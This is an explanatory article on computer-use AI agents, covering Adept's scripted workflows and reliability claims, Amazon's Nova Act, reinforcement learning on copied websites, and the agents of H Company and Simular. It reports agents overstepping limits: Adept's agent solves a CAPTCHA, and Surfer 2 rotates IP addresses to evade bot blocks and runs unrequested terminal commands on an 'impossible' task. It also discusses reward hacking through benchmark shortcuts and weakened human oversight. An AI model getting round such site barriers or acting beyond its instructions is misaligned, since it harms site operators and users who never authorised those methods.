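goToURL(accountsPage);
click("Overdue invoices");
click("The first invoice in the list");
click("Send reminder");
```

For `click("Compose")`, an example from Adept's post, the model looks at the screen and returns `clickBox("Compose", [52, 75, 634, 979])`, where the four numbers mark out a box around the button. Another part of the program then sends a click to the page. The script is more flexible than conventional RPA because the button can move or change its hidden identifier as long as the model still recognises it. But the order of the actions never changes, and the agent cannot add extra ones.

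The weak point is the third line. If the accounting company changes the list to show the newest invoice first, the script opens the wrong invoice and sends the wrong customer a reminder. Every command has worked, so no error message appears. The author can avoid this by leaving that one choice to the model:

```
goToURL(accountsPage);
act("Open the invoice with the oldest due date");
click("Send reminder");
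```

The `act()` command starts a loop in which the model makes a plan, issues commands such as `click()`, looks at the result and decides what to do next. It can sort the list or scroll through it, depending on what the page requires. In one workflow log that Adept published, the agent reviews its last action and the current screen before it chooses the next element to click. The retry calculation depends on this kind of checking. The author has kept the last click fixed, which is sensible because that click can't be undone.

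The third version is a sentence:

```
Open the accounting software, find the invoice with the
oldest due date and send the customer a reminder.
```

This version takes seconds to write and is the most likely to keep working after a redesign. If the "Send reminder" button moves into a menu, the agent can look for it there, while the other two versions would probably stop. But this version also gives the model the most opportunities to go wrong. The model might remind every overdue customer or edit the message, because the author hasn't ruled out either.

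Scripting steps can make an agent much more reliable. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the author scripts 15 of them so well that they almost never fail. If the model gets each of the other five right 95% of the time, the task succeeds $0.95^5$, or about 77%, of the time, up from 36% when the model handles all 20. If the agent also notices 80% of its errors at those five steps and retries once, the success rate rises to 94% with the same model, which is close to what Adept claimed for its customers.

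The author can add checks too. AWL includes `if` statements and a command, `answerQuestionAboutScreen()`, that asks the model a question about the screen and stores the answer. In an example on Adept's help page, the model reads a company's market value from a financial site this way before clicking on the latest quarterly report. An invoice workflow could read back the saved total, compare it with the figure from the PDF and stop if they differ. The same model would do both readings, so it could misread the same digit twice, but the check would catch a total typed into the wrong field.

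Adept advertised the agent as reliable, resilient to changes and easy to instruct. The three versions show that a workflow's author has to trade these qualities against each other, which Adept acknowledged by presenting the versions as a range from prescriptive to open-ended. The main example in Adept's post reads a PDF of people who attended an event and enters the first person's details into HubSpot, a sales database. Adept wrote that adapting this to Salesforce meant changing the address and a few field names and took less than five minutes, which supports the claim that the agent is easy to instruct. Adept attributed the agent's resilience to the model evaluating each screen afresh, but gave no measurements of it.

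Later evidence suggests that even superficial changes affect reliability a little. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed the desktop's appearance but not the tasks, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed on all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's share also fell, though not by a statistically significant amount, and Kimi 2.5's barely changed.

### The claim of over 95% reliability

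Adept published only one reliability figure for its product, in a list of caveats in the post that introduced Workflows. The company acknowledged that some sites worked better than others, but said its enterprise customers experienced more than 95% reliability "by working directly with us to enable their workflows".

Adept was reporting on its own product. It did not say who had counted the successes, how many customers or runs the 95% figure covered, or which workflows it included. It also did not define reliability. The figure could be the share of steps that succeeded, in which case a 20-step workflow could fail almost two times in three, or the share of complete workflows that succeeded, in which case the agent's steps were nearly perfect. It is also unclear how Adept classified runs in which the user corrected the agent, or runs that finished normally but saved a wrong number.

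Adept's later posts did not give error rates either. In January 2024 Adept (2024) announced Fuyu-Heavy, a larger model that would "shortly be powering our enterprise product". Adept wrote that it tested its models internally on agent work, but the scores it published came from general tests. On MMMU, which asks exam-style questions about images, Fuyu-Heavy scored 48.3 and Google's Gemini Pro 47.9. Answering a question about dividends from a table is evidence that a model can read a table, but not of how often it would complete an invoice. The August 2024 post on AWL also contains no error rates.

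Measuring reliability convincingly would not have been especially difficult. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a method in which testers run each task five times with identical settings and discard runs that failed for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a crashed test machine or an exhausted account. They then estimate each task's probability of success, $\hat p$, and calculate $\hat p^k$, the chance that it would succeed $k$ times in a row. A workflow that runs once a day with a 95% success rate has a 77% chance of getting through a five-day week without a failure.

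Five runs are enough to expose an erratic workflow, but far too few to establish that it is 95% reliable. To be 95% confident that a workflow succeeds more than 95% of the time, a customer would need to see about 59 successes in a row, because an agent with exactly 95% reliability would achieve such a streak less than one time in 20. A firm with hundreds of invoices a month could complete that many runs in a few days.

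The customer would also need results for each workflow separately, because an overall pass rate can stay the same while individual results change. In *ComponentBench*, GPT-5 mini, working from pixels, passed 52.5% of the tasks in each of two identical runs. Yet 17.3% of the tasks had a different outcome the second time, with new passes and new failures cancelling out.

Even so, the claim is plausible if Adept meant carefully prepared workflows. Its staff could choose suitable tasks, script the difficult steps and keep adjusting the instructions until the agent stopped failing, much as RPA developers do with their scripts. But the figure doesn't measure how well ACT-2 would do on a site that Adept's staff had never seen, which was the ability Adept had advertised with ACT-1. Adept itself makes this distinction by attributing the high figure to customers who had its help.

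Even if the 95% figure were accurate, the agent would fail on ten of every 200 invoices. A clerk could enter those ten by hand in half an hour if the software rejected them, but would have to check all 200 if the agent saved them with wrong totals. The product's value therefore depended heavily on how many failures were of each kind, and Adept did not publish that breakdown.

### Keeping a person involved

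Adept addressed the remaining errors by designing its agent to work under human supervision. It gave safety as the reason, writing that it shared "the community's concerns about the safety of fully autonomous agents." While someone was creating or testing a workflow, the agent could perform one action at a time. Afterwards it could run all the actions automatically, with each step visible on the screen.

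A person running the workflow step by step has time to stop the agent before it presses Send, but in an automatic run they may see the click too late to prevent it. Oversight is weaker still in Adept's recruiting example, where the workflow runs in a background tab "while the recruiter moves on to other work". The agent may still be visible in principle, but a recruiter working in another tab can't see its steps, and by the time they check the result, the candidate has the email.

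Saved workflows did improve on ACT-1 in one way, by partly addressing critics' objection that people who use an agent for unfamiliar tasks can't judge its work. In Adept's Shopify example, an experienced colleague teaches the agent to create discount codes, and a new store manager then runs the workflow. The colleague can check the steps once, during testing, so the manager relies on that person's knowledge as well as the model's. This works as long as the website and the task stay as they were then. If a discount is unusual or a page has been redesigned, the manager has to judge the agent's work and may not recognise a mistake. Later products that used real accounts would test how well people supervise agents in practice.

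Supervision by the user also does not protect people whose interests differ from the user's. One workflow in Adept's August 2024 post takes contact details from a contract PDF and searches a state database to see whether the person has an active licence. Along the way, the agent solves a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep automated programs out. Adept explained that the agent solved it "because it was instructed to do so".

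The demonstration succeeds as a test of reliability because the agent followed its instructions and reached the database. Checking that a contractor holds a licence is also a reasonable goal. But the agency that runs the website had put up a barrier to keep programs out, and the workflow's author instructed the agent to get past it. A person watching the run would have had no reason to stop the agent, because it was doing exactly what the author had asked.

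## Amazon's Nova Act, built by the former Adept team

In June 2024, Adept announced that Luan and several other co-founders were leaving, according to Reuters' *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts*. By August, when Adept published its licence-checking workflow, most of the people who had built its agent worked for Amazon. The co-founders who left built Nova Act, an agent for web browsers, at Amazon.

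### The deal of June 2024

Adept gave the cost of training its own models as the reason. Its announcement, quoted by GeekWire, said that pursuing both general intelligence and a product for firms "would've required spending significant attention on fundraising for our foundation models". Foundation models are large general-purpose models, like the Fuyu family behind Workflows, that developers adapt to particular products. Adept had already raised about $415 million, but *Amazon Onboards Adept*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that even this could not sustain the expense. The article disclosed that DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board. Adept had also talked to Meta, which decided against a deal.

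In 2022, Adept's founders presented building the product and pursuing general intelligence as a single project, in which daily use would provide feedback to improve the models. Two years later, Adept said the two goals were competing for the company's attention.

Amazon hired Luan and four other Adept co-founders, Augustus Odena, Maxwell Nye, Erich Elsen and Kelsey Szot, along with much of the staff, but did not buy the company. Vaswani and Parmar had already left to start Essential AI. Amazon also paid to license Adept's agent technology, its models and a few datasets. The licence was non-exclusive, so Adept could keep using the technology and license it to others. About 20 people stayed at Adept under a new chief executive, Zach Brock, previously the head of engineering. They said they would concentrate on agents, using Adept's existing models.

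Reports differ on how many people moved. GeekWire first reported that the co-founders and "a few other employees" did, while *Amazon Onboards Adept* reported two thirds of the staff. LinkedIn listed about 100 employees at the time, so two thirds would be roughly 67 people, which fits GeekWire's later description of several dozen.

The form of the deal interested regulators. Companies in the United States must notify the government before completing a large merger, but hiring a startup's leaders and licensing its technology can achieve much the same result without one. In July 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, informally asked Amazon for more details about the deal, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-FTC seeking details on Amazon deal with AI startup Adept, source says*. Reuters cited one unnamed person and noted that such requests do not always lead to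 an investigation. The FTC was already looking into whether Microsoft had used a similar deal with the startup Inflection, including a licence fee of roughly $650 million, to avoid disclosing a merger. Amazon did not reveal what it paid Adept. GeekWire's February 2026 look back at the deal said only that the FTC had reportedly examined it in 2024.

Adept had lost most of the people who knew how to train its next model, and it had already decided that it couldn't afford to train that model. On paper, it remained an independent competitor with the same technology.

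In December 2024, Luan's team at Amazon became the core of a new research group, the Amazon AGI (artificial general intelligence) Lab. The lab's *Amazon opens new AI lab in San Francisco* gave its first aim as developing agents that can act "in the digital and physical worlds". Its first major release was Nova Act, a model with a set of tools for developers. Amazon unveiled it in March 2025 and made it generally available through its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), that December. Developers combine plain-language instructions with Python code, much as Adept's workflows had mixed `act()` with fixed commands.

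### Why one click takes several events

Amazon AGI Lab says its early agent handled everything from the user's request to the final click, but small errors multiplied over a task and too many attempts failed. The team therefore set planning aside and worked on perception, the lab's term for grounding, and on actuation. People wrote the plans themselves in a scripting language with commands such as `click('blue button')`. The lab mentions neither Adept nor Nova Act in this account, but the language closely resembles Adept Workflow Language, so part of the work probably began at Adept.

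Suppose the agent has typed an invoice total and now has to press Save. The page might respond to each of the events that make up a person's click:

| Event | Cause | What the page might do |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | The pointer reaches the button | Display a menu |
| Button down | The user presses the mouse button | Start a drag |
| Focus change | The Save button becomes active and the total field does not | Check the total and recalculate the tax |
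| Button up | The user releases the mouse button | End a drag |
| Click | The press and release are complete | Save the invoice |

An agent that sends only the last event could save the invoice with the old tax figure. This would be worse than a click with no effect, because the page would appear to have worked.

The team's first design sent only the click event, through a browser command called `element.click()`, and it often worked.

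The second design reproduced the whole series, including mouse movement, hovering and changes of focus. It also had to reach parts of a page that an ordinary search of the page's code misses. Developers can seal off a component, such as a date picker, in a shadow DOM, or embed one page inside another in an iframe, as online shops often do with payment forms. To reach a button inside nested iframes, the agent's program passed messages from each frame to the next. Reliability improved significantly, but the system needed a lot of maintenance and still failed in some unusual cases.

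The lab doesn't describe those cases. One likely cause is that browsers, for security, mark events created by a script as untrusted and withhold some of their normal effects. For example, a script can create a key-press event for 7 without a 7 appearing in the field.

For the third design, the team moved to Playwright, an open-source framework for controlling browsers. Playwright operates the browser from outside the page, so the browser generally treats its clicks and keystrokes as real input. Playwright's many contributors also deal with odd websites, which the team had been handling one by one as new ones kept appearing. The team kept much of the structure of its second design and reported better reliability with less maintenance.

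Moving to Playwright improved clicking but meant giving up the team's original goal of performing actions inside any browser without special permissions or infrastructure. Playwright required new server software and support for browsers running on remote machines. An agent in the user's own browser can use any accounts the user is logged in to there, but a remote browser starts without them, so someone has to log in again or give the agent the credentials. Giving the agent access to accounts therefore became a more deliberate decision, which is safer in one way, but passwords or login sessions may have to leave the user's computer.

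The lab also says an agent may have to hand over to the user at a login prompt or CAPTCHA. In Adept's licence search, the agent had solved the CAPTCHA itself. A handover at least lets a person decide whether to go on, though the person might just solve the puzzle and let the agent continue.

### What 90% reliability means at scale

The lab reported reliability of "90%+" in early work with enterprise clients. This figure and Adept's figure of more than 95% are both the companies' own claims, and neither company gave the number of runs or the tasks involved. Neither defined success, and the customers may have been different, so the figures don't show that the agent got worse.

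To explain why small failure rates matter, the lab gave the example of a workflow that runs 10,000 times a day. If 90% of complete runs succeed, 1,000 fail every day. If an employee needs five minutes to fix each failure, that adds up to about 83 hours of work a day, more than ten full-time shifts. Reducing failures to ten a day would require 99.9% of runs to succeed.

The figure more likely refers to complete runs than to single actions. If it referred to single actions, an agent that can't correct its errors would fail on around 8,800 of 10,000 runs of 20 steps each, and nobody would call such a workflow reliable. The single-action reading is still possible because the lab, elsewhere in the same account, defines reliability as the guarantee that "an action will execute correctly every time".

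Even a 90% success rate on complete runs would be low for some of Nova Act's later uses. According to AI Engineer, a conference organiser, the software company Sola reported running business-critical processes with Nova Act hundreds of thousands of times a month. At 300,000 runs a month, a 10% failure rate would produce 30,000 failures, and Sola could hardly rely on the agent unless failed runs were very easy to detect and repeat. Its use of Nova Act is therefore some evidence that success rates on well-chosen tasks had risen well above 90%, although the evidence is indirect and comes from a customer in a launch announcement.

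### The employees who watched the screen

An accurate agent can also fail to save time if people watch it work. The lab's team automated tasks at a logistics company, where employees could click "run in the background" and do something else. Instead, the employees watched the automation window, partly because they were fascinated by the mouse moving on its own, but mostly because they worried that the automation would make a mistake.

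The lab had measured the agent's accuracy and considered it good, so it treated watching the agent work as an obstacle. The team removed the animations, replaced the display with a black window, and ran 20 to 30 sessions at once in the background. The agent returned its results in a format that employees could check quickly. The lab reported that employees then finished work much faster and came to trust the system, but it published no times or error counts.

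The employees watched the screen for mistakes, as Adept had intended, but this took up the time the agent was meant to save, and nobody could have followed 30 sessions at once. Checking the results is a better use of an employee's attention, provided that the mistakes appear in the results and someone can still correct them. An employee can compare a few delivery dates with the originals, but a summary of results comes too late to stop the agent from cancelling the wrong shipment.

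The employees became more comfortable with the agent when they could see less of its work. That is reasonable if they had checked enough results to know its error rate. But it could also have happened because they no longer saw the things that worried them, so their greater trust does not prove that the agent deserved it.

### Practising on copies of websites

After improving the model's clicks, the lab returned to planning. To learn to plan, a model must practice whole tasks, and doing so on real websites is risky. AI Engineer describes Nova Act as learning by trial and error in simulated business applications. Amazon trained the model together with the software that controls the browser, so the model learned from the same kind of clicks it would later use. In a post that Mint quoted, Luan wrote that the lab had "scaled up the agent training recipes we invented at Adept" and done new research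 on reinforcement learning.

Garg, Caples and colleagues (2025), in *REAL*, describe a public set of simulated websites that shows how this kind of training can work. They copied 11 popular sites, including Airbnb, Gmail, Uber and LinkedIn, and gave the copies names like Staynb and GoMail. One task on Staynb asks the agent to rebook the last place the user stayed in London for two nights in December, then remind the landlord of the earlier visit. An agent could practise it as follows:

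1. **Task.** A program opens Staynb in a fixed starting state, with the same listings, prices and date every time, and gives the agent the request.
2. **Attempt.** The agent looks up the earlier stay, makes the booking, writes the message and declares that it has finished.
3. **Check.** A program compares the site's stored data before and after the attempt. It looks for specific values, such as the right property and dates.
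4. **Reward.** The attempt earns 1 if every required value matches exactly and 0 otherwise.
5. **Update.** Training changes the model so that it becomes more likely to repeat the actions from successful attempts.

Researchers have several methods for the last step. A common one, which may differ from Amazon's, runs the same task many times and changes the model in the direction

$$\sum_i (r_i - \bar r) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_{i,t} \mid g, o_{i,t}, m_{i,t})$$

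Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$ and $\bar r$ is the average over all attempts. The part beginning with $\nabla$ is the adjustment to the model's internal numbers that would make the action at step $t$ of that attempt more likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25. Every action in the successful attempts then gets a weight of 0.75 and becomes more likely, while every action in the other six gets −0.25 and becomes less likely.

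If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Liu and colleagues had met the same problem in 2018. Garg and colleagues suggest addressing it with partial credit. They divided 63 of their 112 tasks into subtasks with separate checks, so an agent could earn some credit for finding the London property even if it booked the wrong dates.

The method also rewards every action in a successful attempt, including unnecessary ones. An agent that opens three irrelevant pages before booking the right property receives the same reward as one that goes straight there. The rewards for unnecessary actions tend to cancel out only over many attempts, because those actions also appear in failures.

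The automatic check can confirm that the booking exists, but it will catch an unwanted second message to the landlord only if the task's author wrote a check for it. Training can therefore reward an agent for doing more than the user asked, which the lab considers a reliability failure in itself. Garg and colleagues noted that WebArena, an earlier set of simulated sites, had shortcuts that agents could exploit but that would not exist on real sites.

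Their own copies also leave out some difficulties the Amazon team had struggled with. The agent is already logged in, there are no CAPTCHAs and the data never changes by itself. Developers can switch on slow loading and error messages, which helps, but they can only simulate problems they have thought of. An agent trained only on such sites could learn to book a room very well and still be unprepared for a real site that changes its layout or asks for a password halfway through.

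### Nova Act's position on REAL

Garg and colleagues also use the 112 tasks as a benchmark for comparing agents. Some tasks require the agent to change something on a site, and a program checks the stored data, as in training. Others require it to find information, and a language model grades the answer against a written marking guide. If a task involves both, the agent must pass both checks. Developers can connect their agents through Playwright or a lower-level browser interface.

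In the paper's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 46 tasks (41.07%), Gemini 2.5 Pro 43 (38.39%) and GPT-4o 16 (14.29%). All three ran with a simple agent program that the researchers supplied. The models are now old, so the results are a poor guide to current agents.

In the post announcing his departure from Amazon in February 2026, Luan wrote that Nova Act was at the top of "agent research leaderboards like REALBench", referring to the public ranking for REAL. Mint and GeekWire both quoted the claim, but Luan led the team that built the agent, and the passages they quoted give its rank without a percentage.

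An agent could rank first with a score of 50% or 95%, a difference that would matter greatly to a firm deciding whether to let it use the firm's accounts unsupervised. With 112 tasks, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, so two agents a few tasks apart may be equally good. Garg and colleagues built the copied sites for training as well as testing, so a developer could enter an agent already trained on them. Such an agent would probably do worse on unfamiliar sites than its rank suggested.

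The named customers used Nova Act for fairly specific jobs. The car rental company Hertz used it to test its reservation process, and the password manager company 1Password used it to handle sign-ins on hundreds of websites. Testing suits an imperfect agent because a failed run gives an engineer a problem to investigate rather than leaving a customer without a car.

### Departures and the closing of the lab

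Luan wrote that he was leaving "to cook up something new" and wanted to spend all his time teaching AI systems new capabilities. He was the fourth of the five co-founders to leave Amazon. Elsen had left after four months and later became a principal research scientist at the data company Databricks. Odena and Nye stayed for about a year before joining Meta as research scientists. Szot was still on Amazon's AGI team in February 2026. So was Bryan Silverthorn, another former Adept employee, who went on to lead the lab.

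Luan also claimed that Adept's technology and people "now drive computer-use efforts at every major lab". His co-founders' moves suggest that some of Adept's experience spread to other large companies, but they do not show that its technology also spread or that it drives other companies' agents.

The lab lasted only a few months after he left. In July 2026 an Amazon spokesperson confirmed to GeekWire that the company was closing its San Francisco site as part of layoffs in its AGI organisation. The lab had about 80 people at its peak, and more than a dozen of the Adept hires had already left. Amazon would not say how many jobs it was cutting, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Amazon cuts jobs within artificial intelligence team*.

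The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab* interpreted the closure as a retreat from building the most capable models, but other reporting suggests that Amazon was narrowing its strategy. The company told GeekWire that its research on such models would continue under Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher who had joined from the startup Covariant. According to a Business Insider report summarised in Mint's *Amazon layoffs*, Amazon was moving most of its computing budget to a single new model from Abbeel's group and winding down much of the Nova family.

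GeekWire reported that Nova Act remained available on AWS and that customers were still using it. eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life*, also drawing on Business Insider, listed it among the products that Amazon was reportedly still developing. Customers could therefore keep running existing workflows, but most of the people who had started the project had left, and someone would still have to handle changes to websites.

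Amazon's next agent announcement, in December 2026, was a different model called Ergo. Peter DeSantis, who had taken over the AGI organisation, presented it as a reasoning model for business agents and software development. According to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils Ergo AI Model and Agent Security Tools at AWS re:Invent* (2026), he acknowledged that Ergo fell short of the latest proprietary models in Amazon's own tests. Amazon released Ergo's weights, the internal numbers that training produces, so other companies can run the model and build agents on it themselves.

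## Specialist startups against general models at H Company, Simular and Vercept

Adept's founders left for Amazon because the company could not keep paying to train its own large models. Three younger startups faced the same large competitors but focused on tasks that general models did badly, such as finding a small button or staying on course through a long task. H Company in France and Simular in California built agents largely out of other firms' models, while Vercept in Seattle trained a model to recognise what is on a screen. Specialising in this way gives a startup an advantage only until general models get better at the same tasks.

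Former Google DeepMind staff started two of the three firms. Four of them founded H Company in late 2023 with Charles Kantor, who had been at the engineering school CentraleSupélec and at Stanford, according to Journal du Net's *IA : le français H entre directement dans la cour des grands*. Kantor later left, and Gautier Cloix, a former Palantir executive, became chief executive in June 2025. Ang Li and other former DeepMind researchers founded Simular in 2023. At DeepMind, Li had studied catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones. The Korea Herald's *Simular sees Korea’s hardware edge in AI agent era* reported that Simular had raised about $27 million by July 2026.

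Vercept's founders came from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle. GeekWire listed five of them: Kiana Ehsani, the chief executive, who had overseen Ai2's robotics research; Ross Girshick, who was well known for his work on computer vision; Luca Weihs; Matt Deitke; and Oren Etzioni, Ai2's founding chief executive. They started the company in 2024, raised $16 million in January 2025 and had eight full-time employees that year. Vercept saw computer use mainly as a problem of perception, which suited founders with backgrounds in robotics and vision.

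### One task in four parts

H Company described its agent in October 2025 in *Surfer 2*. The agent works from screenshots alone and divides a task among four parts. On WebArena, the set of simulated websites, it used these models:

| Part | Job | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Plans and hands out subtasks | o3 | OpenAI |
| Navigator | Chooses each action | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic |
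| Localizer | Finds the element on the screen | Holo1.5 72B | H Company |
| Validator | Checks whether the work is complete | o3 | OpenAI |

Suppose a bookkeeper asks the agent to compare a supplier's invoice with the original order and to enter the invoice only if the totals match. The work would pass through the parts roughly like this:

1. The orchestrator splits the request into subtasks whose results it can check: find the order total, find the invoice total, compare them, enter the invoice. It gives the first subtask to the navigator.
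2. The navigator looks at the purchasing system's home page. It writes a note of anything useful on the screen, a thought about what to do next and an action, such as "click the search box above the order list".
3. The localizer receives the screenshot and that description, and returns the coordinates of the search box. The surrounding program clicks there and takes a new screenshot.
4. After several such rounds, the navigator answers that the order total is $1,850. The validator reads the history of actions and looks at the last few screenshots. If they show a different supplier's order, it rejects the answer and explains why, and the navigator carries on from the same page.
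5. Once the validator accepts the answer, the orchestrator marks the subtask as done and hands out the next one. If the order turns out to be missing, it writes a new plan.

The browser stays open between subtasks, so the navigator doesn't have to log in and find its place again. H Company says keeping this context cut the number of steps by 30 to 40%.

Dividing the work lets a developer replace one part without retraining the others, but information can get lost between the parts. The localizer works from a short description such as "the search box", and a page may have two. According to *Surfer 2*, even the best localizers fail on 5 to 8% of elements, partly because descriptions are ambiguous. H Company reports that the validator's checks stopped only 15 to 20% of errors before they spread. In the earlier example of a 20-step task with 95% accuracy per step, detecting 20% of errors and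 retrying once would raise the success rate only from 36% to 44%. The real system probably does better than this, because the navigator can also detect some mistakes from the next screenshot.

### What the results say about the parts

H Company tested Surfer 2 on four collections of tasks. The percentages are for a single attempt.

| Test | Tasks | Orchestrator used | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
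| WebVoyager | 590 on live websites | Yes | 97.1% |
| WebArena | 812 on simulated websites | Yes | 69.6% |
| OSWorld | 369 on an Ubuntu desktop | No | 60.1% |
| AndroidWorld | 116 on a phone | No | 87.1% |

The complete four-part agent therefore ran only on the web tests. On the desktop and the phone, the navigator made its own plans. Its worst phone result, 37.5%, came on tasks involving several apps, the kind of work the orchestrator is meant for.

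H Company published no scores with the orchestrator or the validator removed, so the contribution of either is unknown. It did test the agent with its localizer replaced by UI-TARS, an open model from ByteDance. The score fell from 97.1% to 94.7% on WebVoyager and from 87.1% to 81.9% on AndroidWorld. It also fell from 60.1% to 56.9% on OSWorld, but some of that drop occurred because the replacement was a much smaller model. H Company's own small localizer scored 58.4%, so the difference between models of equal size was 1.5 percentage points, or five or six tasks, which could easily be chance. H Company's localizer was useful, but most of the agent's ability came from models that its competitors could also use, and in two cases owned.

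Some of the test conditions also favoured H Company. It corrected 71 WebArena tasks that it considered faulty, and without the corrections it scored 67.4%. On WebVoyager's live sites, it switched between IP addresses to get past blocks on automated visitors, which many business customers would not want done on their behalf.

The paper's claim to exceed human performance on OSWorld depends on giving the agent ten attempts at each task. At least one of the ten succeeded on 77.0% of tasks, while people, who had one attempt each, succeeded on about 72%. An office worker who receives ten finished spreadsheets would also still have to find the correct one.

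One task was to switch Chrome's menus to Korean, which was labelled impossible in the test because the settings offered no way to choose a language. Surfer 2 did it by opening a terminal window, typing system commands and restarting the browser in Korean. H Company left such cases out of its score and presented this one as adaptive reasoning. The agent did what the user wanted, but by a method that the user had not mentioned and might not have allowed.

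### One model for everything

In October 2024, Anthropic released a general model that could use a computer, and OpenAI released Operator in January 2025. In both systems, a single model looks at the screenshot, decides what to do and gives the coordinates. This avoids losing information between a planner and a separate localizer, and training on whole tasks can improve all these skills together.

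Simular's researchers argued for the opposite approach. In *Agent S2* (2025), Agashe, Wong and colleagues wrote that training one model for a specialised skill often weakens its broader abilities, and that planning and precise clicking may suit different models. The added structure in their first system, *Agent S* (2024), had brought uneven benefits. With GPT-4o, it raised the success rate on OSWorld's email tasks from 6.7% to 40% but lowered the rate on spreadsheet tasks from 4.3% to 2.1%.

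Agent S2 had a manager, which wrote a list of subgoals and revised the list after each subgoal, and a worker, which chose the actions. The worker could send each action to one of three grounding tools. A general visual tool found a point in the screenshot from a description, a text tool used text recognition to find the exact first and last words of a passage, and a spreadsheet tool wrote values directly into cells. In one example, the agent tried to select a paragraph in a document with the visual tool, then switched to the text tool after detecting that the selection was wrong.

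Agashe and colleagues compared the system with the single models on OSWorld, allowing either 15 or 50 steps per task:

| Agent | 15 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone | 15.5% | 26.0% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 19.7% | 32.6% |
| Agent S2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.0% | 34.5% |

The two rows with Claude are the most informative because they compare the same model with and without Simular's structure, which added 8.5 percentage points at 50 steps. Simular's lead over OpenAI's agent shrank from 7.3 points to 1.9 when both had more steps, perhaps because a single model can also recover from a bad click if it has enough steps.

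The researchers' tests of individual parts are weaker evidence because they used only 65 tasks. At 50 steps, the full set of grounding tools raised the score from 33.8% to 38.5%, a difference of three tasks. Revising the plan after every subgoal, instead of only after a failure, led to four more completed tasks.

### Simular removes its planner

Six months later Simular published a result that counted against its own design. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025), whose lead author also led the reliability study described earlier, ran Agent S2 with the newer GPT-5, first with the manager and then without it.

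| Version, all with GPT-5 | OSWorld success rate | Model calls per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S2 | 48.8% | 74 | 39 min |
| Agent S2 without the manager | 57.9% | 41 | 19 min |
| Agent S3 | 62.6% | 35 | 15 min |

Removing the separate manager that set subgoals made the agent more accurate and halved the time it took. The researchers explain that newer models can maintain a short plan and change it at any moment, while a manager's subgoals go out of date. For example, an agent told to "open the Export menu" may keep looking for that menu after the screen shows that the command is elsewhere.

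Agent S3 also gained a coding tool. For a job such as changing 500 file names, the agent can write a short program instead of clicking 500 times, then check the result on the screen. Some structure around the model was therefore still useful, but GPT-5 had made the planner unnecessary, even though it had been central to Simular's design six months before. A specialist that fixes a weakness in general models has to expect newer models to make the fix unnecessary, and Simular at least tested for this.

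### Choosing the best of ten attempts

The same paper introduced Behavior Judge, a method that runs a task several times and selects one result. An agent that fails unpredictably will often succeed on another try, so the hard part is recognising the successful attempt.

A model first writes a short account of each attempt. For every action, it compares the screen just before with the screen three seconds later. For clicks, it also sees the clicked point marked and the area around it enlarged, because an agent may proceed as if it had pressed Save when it missed. A second model then reads all ten accounts together, along with the first and last screenshots of each attempt, and chooses the best attempt.

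With the smaller GPT-5 Mini, single attempts succeeded 49.8% of the time. Scoring each of ten attempts separately and choosing the one with the highest score raised this to only 50.4%. Behavior Judge, which compares the attempts side by side, reached 60.2%.

With GPT-5, selection raised the success rate from 62.6% to 69.9%. A simple formula shows where the gain comes from:

$$S = A + Mq$$

Here $A$ is the share of tasks that every attempt solves, $M$ is the share that only some attempts solve, and $q$ is how often the judge picks a successful attempt on those mixed tasks. Of the 361 tasks, 159 were mixed, so $M$ is 44%. The judge chose correctly on 78.4% of them, which implies that $A$ is about 35%. A random choice would have been right on about 62% of the mixed tasks. A perfect judge would bring the total to about 79%, because all ten attempts failed on the remaining tasks.

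The researchers examined the judge's apparent mistakes by hand and decided that in many cases the test's checking program had wrongly rejected a correct solution. With those cases counted in its favor, the judge was right 92.8% of the time. But the researchers re-examined only the cases marked as failures, so the correction could only raise the figure. Among the real mistakes, the model that wrote the accounts had sometimes missed a small detail that would matter in bookkeeping, such as the minus sign in front of a number.

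The gain is expensive. A single attempt cost $0.72 on average, so ten cost $7.20. Writing and judging the accounts adds $0.14 to $1.13, depending on whether the $0.11 listed for the accounts covers all ten attempts or each one. For 100 tasks, a customer would pay roughly $660 to $760 more and get about seven more of them done, or $90 to $105 for each extra success. A person could do most office tasks for less. Writing and judging the accounts also took 11 minutes on average, though delays at the model providers inflated that number.

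A better model can reach the same score in fewer attempts. Four attempts with Claude Opus 4.5 matched the 69.9% that GPT-5 needed ten to reach. The highest score, 72.6%, came from five attempts with each model. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues describe this as surpassing human performance, which earlier researchers had measured at 72.36%, but the difference is less than one task. Gonzalez-Pumariega's team also chose this pair after trying 11 combinations of models on the same test, which tends to inflate the winning score.

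Real accounts are a harder problem because all ten attempts must start from the same state without affecting one another. This is easy with copies of a virtual machine, but the researchers acknowledge that separate machines do not help if the attempts share an email account or a shopping cart. Ten agents told to enter the same invoice in the live accounting software could create ten payments. Like WebGPT's selection among written answers, Behavior Judge works only if the rejected attempts affect nobody. It suits work on a file, where the user keeps the best copy, much better than work that changes somebody else's records.

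### Anthropic buys Vercept

Vercept's product was Vy, a Mac app that recorded a person doing a job across several programs and could then repeat it from a plain-language command. Ehsani told GeekWire that its users included businesses, students and people with disabilities, some of whom connected their own speech-recognition systems to control a computer by voice.

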